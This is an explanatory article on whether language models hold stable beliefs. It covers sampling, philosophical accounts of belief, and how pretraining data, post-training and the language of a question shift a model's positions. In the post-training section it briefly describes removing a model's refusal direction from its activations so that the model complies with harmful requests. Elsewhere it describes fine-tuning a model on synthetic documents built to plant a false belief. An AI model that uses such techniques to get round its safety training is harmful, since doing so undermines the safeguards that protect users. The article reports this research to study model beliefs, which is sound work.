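# Whether language models hold stable beliefs, and how fine-tuning changes their worldviews

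## How a language model produces an answer to a contested question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about politics, religion, science and the assistants' own nature, and the replies often read like the opinions of a well-informed person. Researchers disagree about whether the replies reflect anything stable in the model, but they have found that further training can change the replies, sometimes on subjects that don't appear in the added data.

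A model's position on a question is whatever its answer asserts or recommends, whether or not the model holds an underlying belief. Several steps lead from a question to a position, and changing any of them can change the position.

### From scores to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any given text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The full list is called the next-token distribution. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, stress that each probability depends on the tokens that came before, whether a user typed them or the model produced them. Software picks one token from the distribution, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

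The network's raw output is a score for each token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token with score $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model chooses.

Suppose a survey asks a model whether the voting age should fall to 16 and allows only the replies "agree" and "disagree". Assume each reply is a single token, and the model gives "agree" a score of 1 and "disagree" a score of 0. At temperature 1, "agree" has a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, and "disagree" has 27%. The formula divides the scores by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the gap between them and changes the split to 88% and 12%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

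| Temperature | "Agree" | "Disagree" | Chance that five samples all come out "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 9% |

The scores are the same in every row. A researcher who works at temperature 0 gets "agree" every time and may record a fixed conviction, but the result would be the same whether the score gap was 0.01 or 10. At temperature 1, five samples would all be "agree" only about one time in five.

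*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that consumer chat interfaces do not expose the temperature and that its default value differs between providers. Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical replies in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting small differences can alter the output.

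### Where the scores come from

The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, which developers set in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, software runs the network on a huge corpus of text and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this objective as maximising the sum of $\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the corpus, where $x_t$ is a token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

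Training a network to predict the next token does not reward a consistent opinion. The corpus contains arguments for and against lowering the voting age, and the network has to predict both. Its probabilities also follow human usage only loosely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' probabilities with the share of people who complete a sentence with a given word. When three in four people chose a word, the models gave it a probability of only about 0.25.

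In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same prediction objective to example replies. They may then train on pairs of better and worse replies, and use reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a high reward more likely. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens,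 less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers do it during post-training. Researchers do it afterwards and compare the result with the original model to see what a particular dataset changes.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A network stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix $W$ and trains two thin ones, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

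$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the two together hold about 98,000. For all of GPT-3, the add-on took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the original model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes experiments in which the method matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but fell behind once a dataset exceeded what the add-on could store.

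### What the model reads before the question

An ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. The model can use earlier parts of the exchange only if they are in its context window, the text it can process at once. Context windows are long but finite. In one experiment in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model working on programming tasks had a window of 256,000 tokens, and 4.1% of its runs still failed because they filled it. A model together with the text in its window is called an instance. Two instances of the same model have identical weights but can take opposite positions because their windows contain different text.

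Some of that text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the service places in the window before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the one that the company's chat apps used from September 2026. Under these instructions, the model may withhold its opinions on contested political topics and summarize existing positions instead. It may also decline to give a one-word answer on a complex issue. A survey that asks for "agree" or "disagree" may therefore get neither, perhaps more because of the instructions than because the weights lack a leaning. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that month that crucial portions of the prompt remained unpublished. By the model's own account, its window also held instructions for whichever features were switched on. Researchers who question the model through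 a chat app are therefore testing it together with text they may not be able to see.

### Three quantities that all go by the name of probability

The 73% in the voting-age example is the probability that the next token is "agree". If the researcher asks the question a thousand times at temperature 1, about 730 of the replies will be "agree", so the share of replies that take the position is also 73%. The two numbers match because the reply is one token long and the temperature is 1. In free text, "Yes, lower it" and "I would support that" express the same position in different tokens, so someone has to group the replies by meaning before counting them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty under the name "semantic equivalence". The two numbers can also differ when a model writes out its reasoning before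 it answers. By the end of the reasoning, the final word, whichever it is, may have a probability of 99% in every run, even though three runs in ten end in "disagree".

A model can also state a probability in words, such as "I am 70% confident." It generates those digits the same way as any other tokens, and nothing in the procedure forces them to match its behaviour. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, though it correctly gave 70 and 30 when asked to describe the distribution. When the researchers swapped the two numbers, its single answer changed to B, so the instruction did affect its output.

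Raising the temperature does not fix this. By the softmax formula, a 70/30 split at temperature 1 needs a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured gaps from 3.75 to more than 16 across their targets. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. A small open model has the same problem, and the error appears before sampling. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave "Heads" a next-token probability of 0.678.

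In these tests the model acts out a lottery rather than giving an opinion, but the same gap appears in surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions in the role of various Americans, and pooled the replies. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the survey results and 1 means no overlap, the pooled replies scored 0.46. When the model instead estimated the public's answers in one go, the error fell to 0.22. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already named this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". The 0.22 figure measures how well the model can report other people's opinions, so it shouldn't be read as the model's own confidence in anything.

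Post-training accounts for part of the one-sidedness. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, through its training and measured how far its samples strayed from the distributions it was supposed to produce. On the same scale, the error was 0.24 for the base model and grew with each stage, reaching 0.44 at the end. An assistant's one-sided answer may therefore come partly from post-training, whatever the topic.

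### What a 70/30 split can mean

Suppose a model is sampled many times and agrees with a statement 70% of the time and disagrees 30% of the time. If the statement is that a certain rise in the minimum wage reduced employment, the split may reflect uncertainty about the world, because the studies conflict. But the same split can come from text by people who were certain of their views. If 70% of the people who write about the voting age want to lower it and 30% do not, a perfect predictor of text by an unknown writer should favor lowering it 70% of the time, however much information it had about voting.

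An ambiguous question can have the same effect. A model might firmly agree that "immigration is good for workers" if "workers" means the people who move, and firmly disagree if it means the people already there. If it gave the first reading a weight of 70%, it would look undecided. A model may also be indifferent between the answers but still give them unequal probabilities because of the wording or the order of the options. Indifference can even look like certainty. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, each answered "heads" in all ten samples, with a token probability of about 1.0, although there is no reason to prefer heads.

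A researcher can try to tell these cases apart by changing the prompt. If the answers split because authors disagree, naming the author should reduce the split. If they split because the question is ambiguous, specifying which workers it concerns should reduce it. If the model is indifferent, swapping the order of the options may be enough to change the answer. If the model is uncertain about the world, its answers should respond to new evidence.

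Two instances of a model can state the same probability and still respond quite differently to new evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and then sees one head in two tosses should put the chance of heads at 50%, and so should someone who sees twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first estimate should rise to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how much evidence a model treats its estimate as resting on. They gave nine open models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and recorded how far the estimates moved. An ideal reasoner would treat both forms as worth 64 tosses. The models treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and the count as worth between 9 and 151. The spread nearly vanished when a model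 first wrote out the counts in its reasoning.

### Position, belief, credence and worldview

A reader can identify a model's position from its answer, but identifying a belief takes more evidence. A belief is a state, or a pattern of behaviour, by which a system takes something to be true and acts accordingly, though philosophers differ on what that requires. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A worldview is a set of positions across many subjects, related closely enough that someone who knows a few of them can predict others. If a model's answers on taxation allowed a good guess at its answers on policing and religion, that would be evidence that it has a worldview.

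None of the three probabilities above is automatically a credence, or degree of belief. A next-token probability of 73% for "agree" describes the model's output, and it takes a further argument to infer how strongly the model believes that the voting age should fall. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe credences to these systems generally mean it literally, and that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual experiments may not track them.

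The fact that a language model produces probabilities over words does not settle whether it has beliefs. An observer could in principle assign probabilities to the next word of a person with firm convictions, and a simple table of word frequencies, which has no beliefs, also yields a distribution. Researchers need to find out whether a model's positions stay the same when the wording and context change, whether they fit together and guide what the model does, and whether fine-tuning alters beliefs or only the words the model produces.

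## What would count as a belief, and what would hold it

Suppose a model tells every user who asks that a certain rise in the minimum wage reduced employment. Whether the model believes this depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers treat a belief as an assumption that lets an observer predict what a system will do. Others say it is a pattern in the system's behavior, or a state inside the system that represents the claim as true. A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting another.

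### Beliefs as predictions and as patterns

Interpretationism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a roughly rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes and information. The assumption of rationality is needed because an observer could otherwise fit any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs, as Bryan Wilder, who writes about the psychology of language models, points out. Being predictable isn't enough either, since supposing that a clock believes it is noon doesn't help anyone predict it better.

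Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As Beckmann and Butlin describe it in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the beliefs and desires that an observer attributes must be coherent and fairly simple, and must yield accurate predictions without too much work. Goldstein and Lederman propose a short list of desires: to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets. An observer who also attributes the belief that Paris is the capital of France can predict replies to many questions about travel and history. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls states that a system's behaviour supports in this way "quasi-beliefs", leaving open whether they are real beliefs.

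Dispositional accounts define belief by conduct, without reference to an observer. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares believing something to being an extravert. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to avoid wearing them, to wince at the sight of them, and to think a little less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since a tactful person might keep quiet in front of the friend. It does not matter what kind of brain or program produces the dispositions.

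On Schwitzgebel's view, a system with no conscious experiences could be a borderline believer at best. For language models he therefore suggests a notion that leaves consciousness out, which he calls "belief*". A model has the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it consistently says so when asked and often relies on the claim when answering other questions that depend on it. A model that answered the direct question correctly but put cobalt immediately after manganese in a chemistry exercise would only partly meet this definition.

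Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned this approach into a test. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings, and counted how often a model that accepted the first two claims also accepted the third. They found that models could be fairly coherent on such questions, but warned that question-answering gives only limited evidence about belief. Such questions leave out most of what Schwitzgebel's account covers. For example, a model might endorse a voting age of 16 in a survey but assume 18 throughout when it drafts an election law, and the survey would not detect the inconsistency.

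### Beliefs as inner states

Representational accounts require a state with the right content that plays the right causal role. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason to look for one: the usual ways of getting honest answers from people do not work on models. An economist can pay a person for accurate forecasts. Someone who announces a probability $x$ for a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. For a person whose actual credence is $p$, the expected payment is

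$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-p)(1-x^2)=1-p(1-p)-(x-p)^2$$

which is highest when $x=p$. A person who is 70% confident expects 79 cents from saying so and only 70 cents from claiming certainty. A model cannot receive the money, and there is no obvious reason to think it would care about it. Researchers do, however, have complete access to a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it processes a text. They can search these for a state that marks claims as true or false, using simple classifiers known as truth probes.

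Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, each a matter of degree. The first is accuracy, which means the state should be right about things the model ought to know. A state that marked "Paris is in France" as false half the time would fail. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the score fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

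Coherence requires the state to respect logic and the rules of probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A state that marked "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false would fail. Researchers can check coherence even when nobody knows the answer. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, coherence doesn't show that a state tracks truth, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

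The third criterion, uniformity, requires the same state to represent what the model believes on every subject. A state that did this for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would not meet it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity in real models from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

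Finally, use means that the model relies on the state when it produces text. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, a model that uses the state should stop recommending the umbrella. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, it probably doesn't use the state.

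For political and moral questions, uniformity is the most important criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from tests of accuracy, because those tests require researchers to know the right answer. An internal state identified using claims about capital cities can reveal a model's view of the minimum wage only if the model handles both subjects in the same way. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects more broadly to identifying beliefs from internal states without evidence from behaviour.

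None of the four criteria requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but they hesitate to require it of a model whose weights are changing. So on their account, a model that gives up a claim after fine-tuning may still have believed it before.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both inner states and conduct. They argue that models represent the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. According to their summary of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument, Cappelen and Dever conclude that models have beliefs and desires directly from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions.

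### Does predicting tokens rule out belief?

A common objection is that a language model only predicts tokens, so it believes nothing. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against using words such as "knows" and "believes" loosely. He argues that a bare model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". With two colleagues, he later proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. A model playing a fictional doctor can say "you have a fever" without believing it, just as an actor can on stage.

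Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas because that helps them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that illustrates the point. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The training produced a representation of the board in the model's activations, from which probes could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

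The reply defeats the inference, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs. Knowing the board nearly always helps a network predict the next legal move, but the truth is less helpful for predicting text because people write many false things. A network might do better by representing what a particular kind of author would say. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of argument against attributing minds to models. The first appeals to a model's origins to debunk its apparent mind, and the second holds that its humanlike behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar cases. Researchers can test the second kind by experiment, and it avoids the confusion between how a model was trained and what the training produced.

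Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs "the voting age should fall" has not asserted anything, though a reader can still interpret the sentence as English. Interpretationists would dispute the second premise, since they attribute intentions on the same grounds as beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better experiments alone may not settle them.

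### Credences that experiments may miss

Keeling and Street raise more practical problems with how researchers try to measure credences. If a researcher asks a model how confident it is, the answer is partly random. Asking many times gives a distribution of answers, but this depends on the temperature and on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. With top-p close to zero, almost any model gives nearly the same answer every time. Keeling and Street suggest leaving both settings at 1 to avoid this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees that the resulting proportions of answers reflect the model's credences.

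Reading the next-token probabilities directly brings a different problem, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Suppose a researcher asks whether the minimum-wage rise reduced employment, and the model gives "Yes" 50%, "Definitely" 10%, "No" 20%, "Perhaps" 15% and unrelated words the remaining 5%. Counting only "Yes" puts the credence at 50%. Counting "Definitely" as well makes it 60%, but the credence in the opposite claim is then 20%, and the two do not add up to one. Keeling and Street consider dividing by the total for both sides:

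$$\text{credence}=\frac{P(\text{yes words})}{P(\text{yes words})+P(\text{no words})}=\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.20}=75\%$$

This ignores "Perhaps", which expresses an attitude to the claim, as "Yes" does. Rewording the question can also change every number in the formula. The figures 50%, 60% and 75% all come from the same output, and nothing in it shows which, if any, is the model's degree of belief.

### Weights, instance or persona

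A belief also needs something to hold it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the model itself (its weights), partly because the weights do not change during a conversation and partly because one model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all its behaviour. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message in a conversation and one in Texas the next, and each chip serves many users at once.

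Chalmers instead looks for the holder of beliefs at the level of the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison of an instance to an online shopping cart, which persists as something a customer can fill and empty even though many machines maintain it together. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the "thread", the whole series of instances that carry on the conversation in turn.

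The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even this is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. At each token, a network uses a mechanism called attention to draw on results it stored at earlier tokens. In the open model Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. The links can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature standing for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line. A different model taking over at that point would have to reread the transcript and compute its own states, and it might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the instance to the thread.

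They also take seriously another candidate, the persona, which is the character a model's text expresses. Birch regards such characters as the user's projections, but Keeling and Street (2026) disagree. Long conversations about a chatbot's inner life can move it from the usual assistant to a character that describes itself as conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation with the open model Qwen 3 32B and shifted the stored results from its earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model".

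They consider two ways for a persona to hold beliefs: it might exist only within one conversation, or the same persona might be present wherever the model adopts it. Whether a model's beliefs count as stable depends on which of these is true. For example, a conversation might drift from the assistant persona, which denies being conscious, to a persona called Aura, which claims to be. Two users, in separate conversations with the assistant, might also report different winners of the same recent election, and the model might accept each report.

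| What holds the belief | The drift from assistant to Aura | The two election results |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Unstable | Unstable |
| An instance | Unstable | Stable |
| A persona within one conversation | Stable | Stable |
| A persona across conversations | Stable | Unstable |

The model's replies are the same in every row. A researcher could make any model look stable by counting each changed answer as a new persona, so the boundaries between personas need independent evidence. Beckmann and Butlin find some in a study of 275 roles in three open models. In one model, four dimensions of the activations accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. They call the evidence promising but limited, and it is weaker still on whether personas occupy separate regions or blend into one another.

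There is also a dispute about whether a model predicts what its assistant persona would say, much as a novelist works out a character's next line, or whether there is nothing in the system apart from the assistant. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by fine-tuning the model on about 20,000 machine-written documents, which state that Qwen3 believes a certain claim although the claim is false. A predictor should assert the claim when it is named Qwen3 in the system prompt and deny it when it is named Claude. A model that is the helpful assistant should deny the claim under both names, because it has learned that the claim is false.

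When the error was harmless, such as a mistake about an obscure point of biochemistry, the model usually behaved somewhat like a predictor, repeating the falsehood more often as Qwen3. This effect was much weaker when the falsehood could hurt someone, as with a claim about how a toxic gas forms. When the researchers put the documents in the context window instead of training on them, the model learned what Qwen3 supposedly believed but did not adopt the error. They concluded that the model is mostly well described as being its persona, though they allow that it may have read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate. Even the partial effect complicates the study of beliefs, since the same weights produced the error under one name and the correct answer under another.

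### How stable people's opinions are

It would be unfair to require models to be more consistent than people. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. If a share $s$ of people always repeat their answer and the rest toss a coin, the proportion who match is $s+(1-s)/2$, which equals 65% when $s=30\%$. Converse also found that one of a person's opinions did little to predict another. He called this predictability "constraint", and a worldview requires it.

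Critics replied that vague questions could produce some of the same instability. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), arguing that most people hold considerations that partly conflict. Someone asked about welfare might think of a struggling neighbour one day and a tax bill the next, and answer accordingly. Recent news and earlier questions in the survey make some considerations more likely to come to mind. A person whose answer changes may therefore have had relevant considerations in mind both times, and one answer is not enough to show that they have a settled opinion.

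Converse's figure gives a rough benchmark for models. A model that chooses "agree" with probability $q$ will give the same answer in two independent samples with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. For a 70/30 split this is 58%, a little below the human figure, and a 77/23 split would equal it. The comparison is loose because Converse's figure averages over people who may have been very steady or not steady at all, and his respondents had two years to change their minds. Still, it suggests that researchers should compare a model with people who answered the same question twice, rather than with an ideal person whose answers never change.

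Zaller and Feldman's theory also provides a way to judge changes in a model's answers. A model that shifts its view of the voting age after reading about teenagers who pay tax has responded to a relevant consideration, as a person might. If it shifts because "disagree" now comes before "agree" in the list of options, no new consideration explains the change, and the case for an underlying belief is weaker.

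## Where a model's positions come from

A model's position can come from its pretraining text, the post-training that turned it into an assistant, the language of the question, or the surrounding task and conversation. Outsiders can rarely separate these sources in a commercial model, because most developers publish neither the pretraining corpus nor the post-training data. Researchers therefore either alter small open models and see what changes, or vary the prompt without changing the model.

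### Text from pretraining

A pretraining corpus includes authors who disagree, but it doesn't represent them equally. Text that is free, plentiful and often repeated has more influence on the model, and governments that control the press produce a lot of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such body of text from Chinese newsrooms to chatbots' answers.

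Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts or with 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed those sites would leave most of the copied wording in place.

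To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two datasets had weaker effects. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web text answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country". Because the web text had a weaker effect, training on Chinese text in general probably doesn't explain the change.

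The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with about 50% for other questions. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its main language tended to favour its government, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and they accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. The Llama experiment makes it plausible that state media caused these differences, but it can't show how much state media shaped any commercial model.

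### What post-training changes

In the OLMo 2 measurements described earlier, each stage of post-training made the model's answers more one-sided. The researcher David Rozado found that chat models write more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones, and that base models have a milder lean in the same direction. Post-training may therefore have strengthened a lean that was already in the corpus rather than introduced one.

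Developers also have trouble shifting a model's political lean in the direction they want. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times test of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. By July 2025, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved its answers to the left on about a third, mostly social questions such as abortion, although Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke". An update can change the system prompt as well as the weights, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

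Post-training can also change a model's positions unintentionally. Developers train assistants not to claim consciousness, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) examined what else this training might affect in three small open models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. They altered the models' activations in two ways, without retraining them.

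Earlier work had found that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length one in that direction and $x$ is an activation, the first intervention removes whatever part of $x$ lies along it:

$$x' = x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The altered model complies with harmful requests, and Kim and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for a model without safety training. For the second intervention, they computed the average difference between a model's activations when it affirms that it is conscious and when it denies being conscious. They scaled this difference to a vector $\hat v$ of length one and added a multiple of it to the activations, $x' = x + c\,\hat v$, while the model wrote its answers. They then asked the model to what extent various things have minds, and asked 500 Americans the same questions about animals,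 chatbots and technology.

| Average answer | Unaltered model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind in the model itself (0–10) | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Mind in chatbots (0–10) | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Mind in other technology (0–10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mind in animals (0–10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Mind in humans (0–10) | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
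| Belief in God (1–6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 | – |

Belief in ghosts, spirits and similar beings also rose, by about a third when the researchers removed the refusal direction. They also gave the models 95 questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Both interventions moved the answers closer to the public's, and the consciousness vector moved them more than twice as far as removing the refusal direction did. On a scale from −1 for no to +1 for yes, the unaltered models' average answer on life after death was −0.73. With the consciousness vector, it rose to +0.53, close to the public's +0.61. Scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly.

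Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses ordinary human beliefs along with the claims it targets. The survey answers support this better than the ratings of minds do. The unaltered models' ratings already agreed with Americans' for chatbots and technology, and were clearly too low only for animals. With the vector added, every rating of mind in the table falls between 6.8 and 7.6, so the models attribute nearly as much mind to a machine as to a person. A vector that simply pushed such ratings towards 7 would have produced much the same results.

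Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence about training by comparing Llama 3 8B with its base model. Instruction training widened the angle between the safety direction and the direction for attributing minds from 100° to 110°, while the angle between the safety direction and the direction for reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86°. Safety training and attributions of mind therefore seem to be connected, but the researchers leave open whether a model's other answers change because it denies its own consciousness.

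### The language of the question

Waight and colleagues compared languages on one subject, a country's own government. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 languages on 14 topics, using 11 models from five countries. For each combination of topic, language and model, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A typical request was for a news article about climate change that focused on mitigation and supported environmental policies. The experiment produced about 74,000 passages.

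The researchers used software to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages between the two on a scale from −1 to +1. The neutral point is the average of those positions. Because the model writes both sides itself, the measure doesn't depend on anyone's idea of the political centre. It shows whether a "neutral" article on immigration lies closer to the model's case for or its case against, and whether that changes between Thai and English.

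Only 12% of the variation was systematic, meaning that it followed from the language, topic or model. Language accounted for 62% of that part, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore explained about 7.4% of all the variation, and the choice of model about 1.4%. The other 88% lay between prompts that shared a language, topic and model but differed in genre, subtopic and wording. Switching chatbots changes the positions a user gets less than switching languages does, but both may change them less than asking for an editorial instead of a report.

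Languages hardly leaned in a consistent direction across topics. Two languages that were far apart on democracy might be close together, or reversed, on another topic. The pattern was nevertheless similar across models, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. One possible reason is that every model received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation would look like an effect of the language. Amayuelas and colleagues found that swapping one near-synonym for another moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Word choice could account for a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

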